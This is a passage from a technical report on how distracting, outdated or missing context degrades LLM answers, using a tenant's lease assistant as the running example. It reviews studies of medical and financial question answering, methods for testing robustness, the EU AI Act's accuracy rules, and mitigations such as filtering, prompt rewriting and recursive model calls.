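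The last column covers only the messages for which the researchers had a clinician's answer, so it sometimes exceeds the column before it. MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* describes the effect as a 7 to 9 percent increase in advice to manage at home. But those figures match the rate at which the advice changed in either direction, and changes towards managing at home account for roughly 4 or 5 of those percentage points.

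The colourful rewrites had the largest effect but are the hardest to interpret. A more dramatic description of a symptom might reasonably affect a doctor's view of its severity, and the small model that rewrote the messages may have altered a detail, although the researchers checked its work by hand. The lowercase messages are some of the study's best evidence, because putting a message in lowercase can't change the patient's condition, yet it moved advice towards less care in an extra 5.2 percent of cases.

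The changes worsened the models' advice more for women than for men. Under most of the changes, the models were more likely to alter their advice about whether to see a clinician when the patient was female, and more likely to wrongly advise against a visit. With extra spaces in the message, they made about 7 percent more errors for women than for men. Some changes altered advice about managing at home more often for men, but the models wrongly told a greater proportion of women to stay at home. Similar gaps appeared when the researchers removed the signs of gender and grouped patients by the gender each model guessed.

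Overall accuracy on these messages did not change, so an average would have hidden the extra wrong advice to stay at home and its uneven distribution. This somewhat supports the worry that changes that cancel out across all users can still harm a particular group. The evidence is indirect because Gourabathina and colleagues mostly changed how messages looked or sounded and did not add passages of irrelevant text.

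Doctors may be less easily swayed than models. MIT News reports that in follow-up work, then under review, the same changes did not affect the accuracy of human clinicians. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) provides cases for such comparisons that vary in gender, style and format.

On a separate set of 1,333 cases, most of them from exam questions, the changes lowered diagnostic accuracy by an average of 7.6 points in a conversation of several messages and 7.5 points when the model received the whole case at once. The changes affected these cases more than the patient messages, but the conversation seems to have made no difference. The figures therefore don't support the paper's claim that the problem gets worse in conversation.

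All four models are now old, and Llama-3-8B also classified their advice, so the exact percentages may not hold for newer models or more careful scoring.

### What people leave out

A patient can also give a model too little information. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial at the University of Oxford in which 1,298 UK adults worked through medical scenarios. Participants decided how much of the extra information that researchers had added to the scenarios to pass on to the model.

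Three doctors wrote ten scenarios and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-point scale from self-care to an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the relevant conditions. Every scenario described the person's symptoms, lifestyle and medical history, with more detail than the case required so that participants had to work out what mattered.

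Three groups of participants consulted GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly search engines or websites they trusted. Each person completed up to two scenarios, and the researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3 percent. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5 percent of cases and chose the right course of action in fewer than 44.2 percent. They did no better than the control group at choosing a course of action and worse at naming a relevant condition, where the control group's odds of success were 1.76 times as high.

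A relevant condition came up in 65.7 percent of the conversations with GPT-4o, 67.0 percent with Llama 3 and 73.2 percent with Command R+, or about 69 percent on average. About 26 points of the gap between 94.9 and 34.5 percent therefore arose because no relevant condition came up in the conversation, though the model would probably have named one if given the whole scenario. The remaining 34 points or more arose because people left a relevant condition out of their final answer even though it had come up.

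Users' omissions explain much, but not all, of the first part. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations, one for each combination of model and scenario. In 16, the first message contained only some of the information needed. The person mentioned more symptoms later in only seven of those, either unprompted or because the model asked. Thirty conversations are too few to determine exactly how many of the 26 points came from missing information.

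The models also misjudged what users told them. In two conversations, the model focused on a term that was not central to the case, "pre-eclampsia" in one and "Saudi Arabia" in the other. These distractors occurred naturally, because ordinary users included them while trying to be helpful. In two other conversations, the model's first answer was right, but it added wrong suggestions after the user gave more details.

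The second part of the gap comes from how people read the replies. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34.0 percent of these were correct. People listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, and 38.7 percent of those were correct, so they picked the right suggestions only slightly more often than chance. The wrong suggestions acted as distractors for people, much as an old lease does for a model.

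Two users described the symptoms of a bleed around the brain in very similar messages, but the model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. This is only one pair of conversations, and either chance or the small difference in wording could explain the different advice.

A model can ignore an irrelevant symptom, but it can't use a relevant one that nobody mentions. In MedDistractQA, the added remarks lowered proprietary models' scores by less than 4 points on average, while in the Oxford trial scores were about 26 points lower in the conversation than with the full scenario. The two tests differ too much to compare directly, but both this contrast and the *LexPilot* exercise are reasons to be wary of telling people to include only what matters. An interface that asks about missing facts may help the tenant more than one that asks her to be brief.

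The trial also shows that exam scores are a poor guide to ordinary use. The researchers tested the models on MedQA questions about the same conditions, and in several cases a model scored above 80 percent while the people using it scored below 20. MedDistractQA uses the same question bank, so it can measure how a model handles a distracting sentence but not how well a patient would do with that model.

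When GPT-4o played the patient, it did not reproduce the human participants' results. It named a relevant condition in 60.7 percent of conversations, far more often than real people did, and its results did not predict which scenarios people found hard.

The researchers collected the responses between August and October 2024. Newer models would probably do better when given the scenarios directly, but Bean and colleagues say it is unclear whether people using them would do better. The participants worked from a written description, whereas someone who is ill has to notice and describe the symptoms, possibly while frightened.

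### Statements from the wrong year

Businesses and governments accumulate records that look almost identical. Mansouri, Saad and colleagues write in *FinRank* that company filings repeat similar facts across sections, years and firms, so even an answer with the right number can rest on the wrong evidence. Choe, Kim and Jung (2025) write in *Hierarchical Retrieval with Evidence Curation for Open-Domain Financial Question Answering* that the standard wording and tables of such filings can also cause the search step to retrieve the wrong text. This similarity arises naturally, because firms reuse last year's format to save work and make the figures easy to compare.

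Seekr, an American AI company, measured the effect with 80 questions about US Treasury financial statements, according to *Study finds AI can use wrong document despite retrieval* (Sugue, 2026). The statements were real, but the company chose which ones the models saw together. The table gives the percentage of correct answers.

| What the model received | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|
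| Only the correct statement | 95.0 | 92.5 |
| The correct statement and similar ones from other years | 85.0 | 87.5 |
| Results of a search across all the statements (answered questions only) | 37.1 | 30.4 |

Llama answered eight fewer questions correctly when similar statements accompanied the correct one, and Qwen answered four fewer. If the extra statements had no effect and each changed answer was equally likely to get better or worse, four changes would all go the same way one time in eight, so Qwen's result could easily be chance. Eight changes would all go the same way only one time in 128, so Llama's result is more convincing. Both calculations assume that no answers improved. If some did, more answers changed than these differences show, and the evidence for a real effect is weaker.

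The direction is what we would expect from competition between near-duplicates, but the bottom row shows a much larger loss, most of which occurred because the search step picked the wrong record. A company that runs an assistant over thousands of statements would therefore gain more from better search than from a model that reads more accurately. The middle row is closer to the tenant's situation, because she has already supplied the right lease along with the wrong one.

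Seekr has a commercial interest in the result. It sells AI that it describes as explainable, and Seekr (2025) announced a product for evaluating other models. Ben Faircloth, who leads its AI strategy and research, wrote the study and argues in it that accuracy scores alone can't show whether an answer came from the right document. The study also used Seekr's method for tracing which document shaped each answer, but the drops in the table don't depend on that method, because anyone can count right and wrong answers without it. Both models date from 2024, and Faircloth did not claim a general error rate.

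Current models still make mistakes with Treasury records, though not necessarily the same ones as earlier models. In *TreasuryQA Bench* (2026), agents had to find a single figure in an archive of scanned records, using file-storage tools and software that converts scans to text. Claude Opus 5.5 succeeded in 64.8 percent of attempts and Gemini 4 Argon in 60.0 percent. Most failures were wrong numbers, often off by one digit, which looks more like the agent misread a scan than took a figure from another year. The agents also tended to report the printed figure even when their own check contradicted it. The researchers work for Veris AI, which built the simulated file store, and released the test with the company that supplied the scan-to-text software, so these results aren't fully independent either.

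### Old memories in new answers

The notes that assistants save from earlier conversations can also end up in new answers. Grush (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude quietly get worse over time*, describes several cases from his own use. He once played a pretend stock-market exercise with a chatbot and made clear that it was for fun. Almost six months later, while he was planning real investments, the chatbot told him how much one of his imaginary shares had gained. Gemini also brought a fictional country from an old writing project into an unrelated new one.

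Grush also found that when he changed his editing rules, an assistant could keep both the old and new sets and switch between them. The distractors in these stories arose naturally, but the stories are one journalist's recollections, so they can't show how often saved notes cause errors or help.

Controlled tests of conversation history, such as NoisyBench's unrelated chats and LongMemEval's full histories, give firmer but less direct evidence. *Same Facts, Different Updates* tests how a model's own earlier reply influences it. The model first decides how likely each of two patients should be to receive a medical resource. It then sees the same case with one more sentence about the patients, either with or without its first reply in the context. The paper reports that whether the first reply is included affects the model's behaviour. The added sentence contains new information, so the test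 doesn't isolate distraction.

None of these tests reproduces a product that saves a few short notes and inserts them into a prompt months later. Such notes add far less text than a full chat history, which should reduce the risk. But a note, taken from an old lease, that the tenant must give 30 days' notice would resemble the evidence far more closely than an unrelated chat does. Without the old lease itself, the assistant might not be able to tell where the figure came from.

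## Testing a system before people rely on it

A landlord's company can test its lease assistant on real emails from its tenants. It can't learn from a published benchmark how the assistant will handle those emails, because no benchmark includes them or the company's search software. For each question, the company makes several versions of the input that differ in one respect, then compares the answers question by question.

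### Matched versions of real questions

The team should start with a random sample of messages from tenants, used with their permission. It can replace real names and addresses with invented ones, but it should leave in the irrelevant details, because the test is meant to measure how the system handles them. If the product has no users yet, questions that tenants have emailed to the office are a reasonable substitute. Rare questions for which a wrong answer could do serious harm, such as those about eviction, need a separate sample because a random one may contain only a few.

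Two people who know the tenancy rules then separately write down the correct answer to each question and mark the shortest passages that support it, such as the notice clause in the 2025 lease and the date at the top. If they disagree, the question may be ambiguous, and the best reply may be to ask the tenant for more information. The team then makes the following versions of each question.

| Version | What it contains | Compare with | What a difference shows |
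|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence only | The marked passages and the question | The correct answer | Errors that occur without any clutter |
| Original | Everything the tenant sent | Evidence only | The total effect of the clutter |
| Filler | The evidence, plus unrelated text up to the original length | Evidence only | The effect of a longer input |
| Hard distractors | The same, with some filler replaced by passages on the question's topic | Filler | The effect of similar text at the same length |
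| Evidence moved | The same text as the hard-distractor version, in a different order | Hard distractors | The effect of position |
| Evidence removed | The hard-distractor version, with filler in place of the evidence | The right response, which is to abstain | Whether the system answers without support |

A single score on a long-context benchmark can't replace these comparisons. A system that scores 80 percent might overlook evidence in the middle of a document, or it might find both leases and pick the older one. Reordering the documents might help with the first problem, but it wouldn't help with the second.

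A team that removes evidence to test whether a system abstains must check that the remaining documents don't support an answer. If the team deletes the 2025 lease but leaves the 2023 one, a careful reader would conclude that the notice period is 30 days, so the system isn't wrong to give that answer. To make abstention the right response, the team could delete both leases, or delete only the notice clause from the 2025 lease and leave a visible gap. It must also look for copies of the evidence, such as an email that quotes the new clause.

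Distractors need checking too. Gao and colleagues checked that none of theirs contained the answer. If the answer key gives a notice period of 60 days, that check would catch an email repeating the 60-day rule but miss a signed amendment that shortens the period to 45 days. It is safer to give the whole cluttered version to someone who hasn't seen the answer key. If that person reaches a different answer, the team should correct the key or drop that version.

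### Running the whole product

The team should test the product that tenants will use, including its search step, saved notes and tools. Testing the model alone could mislead, because tools can make the model worse at answering cluttered questions, as Lee and colleagues found. The tests should also use the same settings as the product. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* ran its tests at a temperature of 0 where the model allowed it, and acknowledges that this may overstate the reliability of systems that work best at a higher temperature.

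When software chooses the context, the team can't decide exactly which distractors the model will see, but it can change what the software chooses from. For example, it can run the same questions with and without old leases in the searchable files. The team should also record every passage that reaches the model. If the model wrongly answers 30 days, the team can then check whether the search step missed the 2025 clause or the model received the clause and failed to use it.

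If the assistant saves its answer in its notes after the first run, it may reuse that answer in the second and look more consistent than it is. The team should restore the assistant's memory to the same starting state before each run. For test versions that leave out the evidence, the team must also remove that evidence from the notes and searchable files.

### When the right response is to abstain

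In *Sufficient Context*, Joren, Zhang and colleagues (2024) judge a context sufficient if it supports a definite, plausible answer to the question, and insufficient if it is incomplete, inconclusive or contradictory. Suppose the question is what country Ali lives in, and the context includes only the fact that he lives in Paris. This is insufficient because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding that he took a train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

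The definition doesn't require knowing the correct answer, so software can apply it to new questions as they arrive. Given the definition and one example, Gemini 1.5 Pro matched human labels on 93 percent of 115 difficult cases. With so few cases, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 87 and 96 percent. A check for whether the text contained the known correct answer matched the labels 81 percent of the time.

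However, a sufficient context can still support a wrong answer. The tenant's outdated 2023 lease is sufficient on its own for the answer "30 days", so a check for sufficient context can detect a missing lease but not an outdated one.

Joren and colleagues also found that models abstained less when they received retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet abstained on 84.1 percent of questions without retrieved text and 52 percent with it, while Gemini 1.5 Pro's rate fell from 100 to 18.6 percent. Some of that change is desirable, since the text often supplied the answer. But when the text was insufficient, the models often gave wrong answers instead of abstaining. These models date from 2024, so a team should measure how often its own system abstains or answers wrongly rather than rely on these figures.

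The models also correctly answered 35 to 62 percent of questions with insufficient context. Sometimes they had learned the answer in training, and sometimes the question had only two possible answers. Abstention tests therefore work best with private facts that can't have been in the training data, such as the terms of a particular lease. If the team removes the clause containing the answer and the assistant still says "60 days", that should count as a failure even if the number is right, because the assistant guessed.

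A system that always declines to answer would pass every test in which the evidence has been removed, so the team should also count how often the system declines when the evidence is present.

### Equal scores, different answers

Suppose the team asks 1,000 questions once with clean input and once with clutter, and gets these results.

| | Right with clutter | Wrong with clutter |
|---|---|---|
| Right with clean input | 860 | 40 |
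| Wrong with clean input | 40 | 60 |

The system answers 900 of 1,000 questions correctly with clean input and 900 with clutter, so its accuracy is 90 percent in both conditions. But of the 900 questions it answers correctly with clean input, it gets 40 (4.4 percent) wrong with clutter.

McNemar's test, the usual statistical test for paired results, doesn't reveal this loss. It ignores the 920 questions whose results stayed the same and checks whether the other 80 changed more often in one direction. Because 40 changed each way, the test finds no net difference. The team should therefore report the number of changes in each direction alongside the test result.

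These results also don't prove that the clutter caused the changes, because chance alone could produce the whole table. Suppose the system always answers 820 of the questions correctly and 20 incorrectly, and has a 50 percent chance of answering each of the other 160 correctly. If the team ran the clean questions twice, it would expect 900 right answers each time. Between the two runs, about 40 answers would change from right to wrong and about 40 from wrong to right.

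The simplest safeguard is to run the test without distractors at least twice and count how many answers change between runs. If about 40 change from right to wrong and about 40 from wrong to right, the team has no reason to attribute the original changes to the distractors. If only five change in each direction, the distractors probably caused most of the 40 losses.

The team can then repeat the 80 changed questions, perhaps 20 times in each condition, as Zhang and colleagues did for every question in their study. It should exclude the original runs from this count because it selected the questions based on those runs. If the changes were due to chance, the model will answer the 40 lost questions correctly about equally often with and without clutter. If the clutter caused the changes, the model will answer them correctly mostly with clean input. The team can also use the repeated runs to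 calculate INS and WTD.

### What a perfect result proves

A test with no failures still leaves room for a meaningful failure rate. If a system fails with probability p and the trials are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest failure rate that is reasonably compatible with a perfect result is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

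By what statisticians call the rule of three, a system that completes 300 trials without a failure could still have a true failure rate as high as about 1 percent. To support a claim that the system fails no more than once in 1,000 trials, a team would need about 3,000 trials without a failure. One failure in 300 trials raises the upper limit from 1 percent to about 1.6 percent.

Asking 60 questions five times each does not give 300 independent trials, because a system that gets a question right once will probably get it right again. Three hundred different questions about the same lease aren't independent either, since one confusing clause could affect the answers to many of them. The limit also applies only to questions like those in the sample, so a perfect score on questions about notice periods provides little evidence about how well the system answers questions about eviction.

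### Checks from software testing and engineering

The matched versions resemble an older method from software testing. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020) introduced CheckList, a method and tool for testing language software by changing its input and checking its output. An invariance test makes a change that shouldn't affect the answer. In one such test, the researchers added random web addresses and user names to tweets about airlines, then checked whether sentiment classifiers still gave the same answer. Five systems, three of them commercial, failed on 7.4 to 24.8 percent of the tweets.

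These systems are now of historical interest, but invariance tests are still useful because they don't need an answer key. A team can run them on thousands of unlabeled messages. If adding the parking emails changes the notice period in the reply, something may be wrong, even if nobody has looked up the right figure. However, a system that always answers "30 days" would pass, even when that figure is wrong.

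CheckList therefore includes two other kinds of test. Minimum functionality tests are simple questions with known answers, like the evidence-only version. Directional tests change the input in a way that should alter the output predictably. For example, adding a signed amendment that shortens notice to 45 days should change the answer to 45. An assistant that had learned to ignore everything after the lease would fail this test. In one study, people using CheckList wrote about twice as many tests as those without it and found almost three times as many bugs.

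*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* takes its framework from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. It divides reliability into four parts, which it measures with 12 metrics. Consistency is how similarly a system behaves across repeated runs, and robustness is how well it holds up when conditions change. Predictability is how well its stated confidence matches its results, and safety covers how often it breaks rules and how much harm that causes.

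The outcome consistency score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that succeeds in all five runs scores 1, and so does one that fails in all five, because the score doesn't measure accuracy. An agent that succeeds in four of the five scores 0.36, and one that succeeds in three scores 0.04.

One study tested 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on general research tasks and simulated airline customer service. Newer models were only slightly more reliable overall, though they improved more on customer service than on research. Most models coped well with failed tools and altered data formats, but many were still sensitive to rewording of the instructions.

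To measure the effect of distractors, the framework needs to add a test with irrelevant text and a score that compares answers question by question. Its current robustness scores compare only averages, dividing accuracy under changed conditions by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. The system that lost 40 right answers and gained 40 others would score 900/900, or 1, the same as a system whose answers never changed.

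### Mistakes in the marking

People rarely have time to mark thousands of replies, so teams use software, which makes its own errors. Gao and colleagues first counted a reply as correct if it contained the expected words. On one dataset, this wrongly rejected 36 of 200 replies, for example because a model wrote "three" instead of "3". The same method can also accept wrong answers, such as "You must give 30 days, not 60" when the correct answer is 60.

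They then used GPT-4o-mini as a grader, and a manual check of 400 replies found that it had wrongly rejected 17 (4.25 percent). That may be accurate enough for comparing averages, but the errors can hide real changes in a count of changed answers. Suppose a system gives the same 900 correct answers with and without clutter, and the grader independently rejects 4.25 percent of them each time. The results would show about 37 false changes in each direction, almost as many as in the worked example. A person should therefore read both replies to every question whose mark has changed.

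Distractors can also mislead the grader. Gao and colleagues gave their grader only the passage containing the evidence, the question, the correct answer and the reply, and left out the distractors. A team should do the same, and should check a sample of both accepted and rejected replies.

The answer key may also contain errors, and an agent that confidently solves a task will look overconfident if the key marks it wrong. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* used only 26 of its benchmark's 50 airline tasks because earlier work had found errors in the other 24. Leaving those out especially improved the measured match between the agents' confidence and their success.

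### Tests that go out of date

A passing result applies only to the combination of model, instructions, search software and files that was tested. When the supplier updates the model, the team should rerun every question, including those the old version handled well, because the new version may fail on different ones.

The correct answers can change as well. If a new law sets a minimum notice period of 90 days, an assistant that correctly applies it would fail last year's test. Each entry in the answer key therefore needs a date and a source. The team should also regularly add recent messages to the test and withhold some questions from the people who adjust the system, who might otherwise tune it to the test.

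A new grader can make an unchanged system appear to improve or decline. If the team saves the old replies, it can grade them again with the new grader and see how much of the change in scores comes from the grading.

### Setting a pass mark

The pass mark should depend on the cost of a mistake. Suppose a wrong answer about notice costs a tenant $1,500 in extra rent, while an abstention costs her $10 worth of time to call the office. An assistant that answers every question and is wrong 2 percent of the time costs tenants an average of $30 per question. One that abstains on 10 percent and is wrong on 0.5 percent costs them $8.50, even though it gives fewer correct answers.

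Under these assumptions, the assistant should answer a question only if its chance of being wrong is below 10/1,500, or about 0.67 percent. By the rule of three, the team would need about 450 independent answers without a mistake to support a claim that the average error rate is that low. If a wrong answer about which day the bins go out costs $20, answering is worthwhile at any error rate below 50 percent, so the two questions need different pass marks.

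The assistant also needs a way to estimate when it is likely to be wrong. Joren and colleagues combined a model's rating of its own confidence with a check for sufficient context. When the share of questions answered was the same, this was sometimes more accurate than using confidence alone. The gain was over 5 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro when it answered about 70 percent of one dataset, but in at least one other case there was no difference. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* found that newer models' stated confidence matched their average success better. On the research tasks, however, their confidence was not noticeably better at separating successes from failures, which a cut-off requires.

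The pass mark should also be stricter when no one reviews the output. An agent that succeeds on 90 percent of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may still be useful to an employee who checks its drafts, but it is not reliable enough to send notices to tenants by itself. Whoever sets the mark should include the rent that a tenant would lose, because the company may be tempted to count only its own costs.

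### What EU law requires

*Article 15* of the EU's AI Act sets accuracy and robustness requirements for systems that the Act classes as high-risk. These systems must reach an "appropriate" level of both and perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Providers must state the accuracy levels and the relevant metrics in the instructions for use. The systems must also be "as resilient as possible regarding errors, faults or inconsistencies", including those that arise from interaction with people or other systems.

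Cluttered messages and conflicting documents could plausibly count as such inconsistencies, though the article doesn't mention irrelevant text. It also sets no numerical threshold and doesn't explicitly require a count of changed answers. The provider in the worked example could declare 90 percent accuracy without mentioning the 40 lost answers, unless a regulator or technical standard required more. The article requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and ways of measuring robustness.

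These duties do not apply yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act, partly because the technical standards for compliance were late. According to VdA, a Portuguese law firm, the high-risk rules will apply to stand-alone systems from 2 December 2027 and to those built into regulated products from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review gives employment, education and credit assessment as examples of stand-alone uses, and medical devices as an example of a regulated product. A tool that assesses a tenant's credit might therefore count as high-risk, but an assistant that only explains her lease probably would not.

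The Act also requires providers of high-risk systems to have a plan for monitoring them after release. The amended law gives the Commission until 2 September 2027 to publish guidance and a template for that plan, three months before the rules for stand-alone systems take effect.

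## Filtering, training and system design

If the lease assistant fails its tests, the landlord's company can change what text reaches the model, how the model processes it, how developers train the model, or what the tenant sees afterwards. Filtering the text before it reaches the model can remove distractors entirely, but it can also remove the evidence the model needs.

### Removing text before the model reads it

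The safest way to filter out text is to use facts about a document rather than its wording. If a company records which lease is in force for each flat, its search step can leave out replaced leases, so the model doesn't have to choose between two nearly identical clauses. This works only while the record is accurate.

A filter or reranker rates each passage by how useful it looks. To find out how much filtering could help, Gao and colleagues shortened contexts of about 131,000 tokens in steps of roughly 20,000. One series began with 80 percent hard distractors and 20 percent random Wikipedia passages, and they removed only hard distractors. The other began with those proportions reversed, and they removed only random passages. They kept the evidence in every context.

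Shortening contexts to as little as 47,000 tokens improved Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B by about the same amount whichever kind of text the researchers removed. At that length, hard distractors still made up 44 percent of the first series, or roughly 165 passages. Results differed clearly only at 27,000 tokens, when the first series had about six hard distractors left and the second consisted almost entirely of them. When the researchers shortened contexts without changing the mix, accuracy also rose by similar amounts whether hard distractors made up 20, 50 or 80 percent of the text.

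The attention formula does not predict these equal gains. With margins of 8 for random text and 2 for hard distractors, shortening the first series to 47,000 tokens should raise the evidence's share of attention about fivefold, while the same cut in the second series should barely change it. Random Wikipedia passages probably draw more attention than a margin of 8 implies, because that figure comes from repeated sentences about grass and sky. Still, the equal gains suggest that something else about long contexts, perhaps the distance between the evidence and the question, was also hurting the models' performance.

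Gao and colleagues advise developers to prioritize precision over recall. Precision is the share of retrieved passages that are useful, and recall is the share of useful passages that the search step retrieves. A strict search step that returns five passages will usually have higher precision than one that returns 50, but it is more likely to miss the 2025 lease. The evidence was always present in these experiments, so they measured the benefit of a strict search but not its main risk, which is missing the evidence.

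### When a filter is worth using

Suppose the assistant answers 80 percent of questions correctly without a filter, and 92 percent when a filter has removed distractors and kept the evidence. Suppose also that it always fails when the filter drops the evidence. If the filter keeps the evidence with probability r, filtering raises accuracy only when

r × 0.92 > 0.80, which gives r > 0.87

A filter that keeps the evidence 90 percent of the time raises accuracy to 82.8 percent, but one that keeps it 85 percent of the time lowers accuracy to 78.2 percent. The filter must keep the evidence more often if the model already copes well with distractors. If accuracy without the filter were 90 percent, the filter would have to keep the evidence almost 98 percent of the time to avoid lowering accuracy.

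A filter is more likely to remove something necessary when a question needs several passages. If it keeps each necessary passage 95 percent of the time, independently, it keeps both of two passages 90 percent of the time but all of three only 86 percent, which is below the break-even point. The tenant's question needs both the notice clause and the date of the lease, which may be on different pages.

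A filter's effect on the average cost also depends on whether the assistant can tell when evidence is missing. At the earlier costs of $1,500 for a wrong answer about notice and $10 for an abstention, a 20 percent error rate without a filter costs tenants an average of $300 per question. With a filter that keeps the evidence only 80 percent of the time, the assistant gives fewer right answers, but if it abstains whenever the evidence is gone, the average cost falls to $98. If it answers from the 2023 lease instead, the cost rises to $396. A team should therefore pair a filter with a reliable way of abstaining and test the two together. It can measure r directly by checking how often the filter keeps the passages that reviewers marked as evidence.

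### Telling the model what to ignore

The simplest fix is to add a sentence to the prompt telling the model to ignore irrelevant information. This adds almost no computation, but it helped only a little in the arithmetic tests by Shi and colleagues and made no significant difference on the medical questions. The model also still has the difficult task of deciding which information is irrelevant.

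In *System 2 Attention (is something you might need too)*, Weston and Sukhbaatar (2023) tried removing the distracting text instead. They asked a model to rewrite the input, keeping only the useful parts, and then to answer from the rewritten version. In one problem, Megan has 5 pieces of candy, Mary has three times as many and adds 10 more, and Max has 1,000 more books than Mary. LLaMA-2-70B-chat, an open model from 2023, included the books in its calculation and answered that Mary had 328 pieces. When it rewrote the problem first, it left out Max and correctly answered 25.

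Rewriting raised the model's accuracy from 51.7 to 61.3 percent on arithmetic problems that included an irrelevant sentence on the same topic. Simply telling the model to ignore such sentences did not consistently improve accuracy. Rewriting helped more on 200 trivia questions in which users also gave their own opinion of the answer, such as "I think the answer is Johnny Depp but I'm really not sure". Accuracy rose from 62.8 to 80.3 percent, close to the 82.0 percent the model scored without the opinions. The tenant's remark that she thinks the notice period is 30 days is the same kind of distractor.

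Rewriting requires a second call to the model, and for a long document the model must also write out everything worth keeping. The model can discard something the answer depends on. The researchers tried keeping the original text alongside the rewritten version, which protects against that loss but leaves the distractors in the context. Rewriting also removes users' opinions when they are right, and the model did better with those opinions than without them. The method resembles having a model restate the evidence first, as Du and colleagues did, and both fail if the model picks the wrong lease.

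Developers with access to a model's internal calculations can also limit which text its attention heads draw on. Kukreja, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *The Intrusion Pathway*, looked for heads that contributed less to the right answer when they attended to irrelevant text. They then stopped about ten such heads in each model from drawing on any text before the question. Across four tasks, this recovered an average of 57 percent of the accuracy lost to irrelevant text and preserved most of the benefit of helpful text.

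The choice of heads matters because a broader change did much more damage. When the researchers replaced the output of every head in the middle layers with its output without any added text, the correct answer regained 41 to 90 percent of the score it had lost to irrelevant text. But the same change removed 45 to 87 percent of the score the correct answer had gained from text that stated it.

This repair needs no retraining, and the heads chosen on one task also helped on others. But the irrelevant text in these experiments, such as "Computers are useful" before a question about Germany's capital, contained no competing answer. The tenant's old lease does contain one, so the 57 percent figure may not apply to her. The models used to find the heads were also small and open, and a company that rents a model through an online service can't alter its attention heads.

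### Splitting the work among separate calls

Another approach, described in *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025), stores the input as a variable in a programming environment, so no single context holds all of it. The main model initially receives only a description of the input, such as its length and first few words. It then writes code to search the text or split it into pieces, and the code can send any piece to a separate language model call. The main model gets back only a short extract of what the code prints, and the process ends when the code stores a final answer.

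For the tenant, such a program might process each document in a separate call that requests the notice period, the date and any statement that the document replaces another. The main model could then compare the replies. The dates are necessary because a call that receives only the 2023 lease will correctly report 30 days and can't detect that a newer lease exists.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method with GPT-5 on four tasks. One consists of multiple-choice questions about large collections of code, and another of research questions about 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires the model to sort nearly every entry in a long list into categories and combine the results, while OOLONG-Pairs requires it to find pairs of entries. OOLONG-Pairs scores count both missed and wrongly included entries, and the other scores are percentages of the available marks. An asterisk means some or all of the inputs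 were too long for the model's context window.

| Method, using GPT-5 | Code | Research | OOLONG | OOLONG-Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole input in the context | 24.0* | 0.0* | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Summarising as the context fills | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Coding agent, input in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive method, no separate calls | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive method, with separate calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |

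The first two columns mostly show the benefit of keeping an oversized input outside the context, because an ordinary coding agent that read the input from a file did slightly better on both. Separate calls mattered more on the last two tasks, in which the model has to interpret almost every line. On OOLONG, the recursive method cost an average of $0.43 per question, about three times as much as giving GPT-5 the whole input, and a few runs cost far more.

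Alizadeh, Shojaee and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive Language Models Meet Uncertainty*, question whether the method works because of the separate calls. In their own runs with GPT-5, removing the calls raised the score from 59.5 to 65.2 on code and from 86.0 to 89.7 on research questions, and lowered it only from 53.0 to 50.5 on OOLONG. They also report that the recursive method often does worse than the plain model when the input fits in the context window. But it beat the plain model by 9 points on their OOLONG inputs, which at 131,000 tokens fit in GPT-5's window. The losses probably come from shorter inputs, since Zhang and colleagues found a consistent advantage for the recursive method only above about 16,000 tokens.

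Alizadeh and colleagues work at Apple and were promoting a rival method, which raised GPT-5's OOLONG score to 65.5 but requires eight attempts at each question. It takes the most common answer, then uses the model's stated confidence and the length of its reasoning to choose among the attempts that agree.

A small independent test also found that the method can make a model slower and less accurate on an easy task. Wang (2026), in *Think, But Don't Overthink*, gave DeepSeek v3.2 20 questions that each required finding one phrase in a long text. The plain model answered all 20 correctly in an average of 3.6 seconds. With separate calls, the model answered 17 correctly and took 89.3 seconds, and when those calls could make further calls, it answered 14 correctly and took 344.5 seconds. In one failure, the question asked for the "magic numbers" in the text, and the model listed the magic numbers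 of nuclear physics, which it had learned in training.

Wang also reports that the recursive method raised DeepSeek's OOLONG score from 0 to 42.1 percent. According to an appendix, the plain model scored 0 because it found the answers but wrote them in the wrong format, so the increase is weak evidence of how well either version read the text. Kimi K2, which followed the format, fell from 86.6 to 60.0 percent with the recursive method. All of these figures are imprecise because each setting was run only once, on 20 questions.

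The case for using the recursive method on a pair of leases and an email thread of 20,000 tokens is therefore weak. The method suits a company that must check thousands of leases, but the main results provide little evidence of how well it handles near-duplicates, because the other documents in the research task were chosen at random and OOLONG mainly tests whether a model can process every entry. *Recursive Agent Harnesses* (2026) extends the idea by giving each call the tools of a full agent, including the ability to start more agents up to a set depth. The deeper runs in Wang's test are a reason to keep that limit low.

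### Clearing and summarising an agent's history

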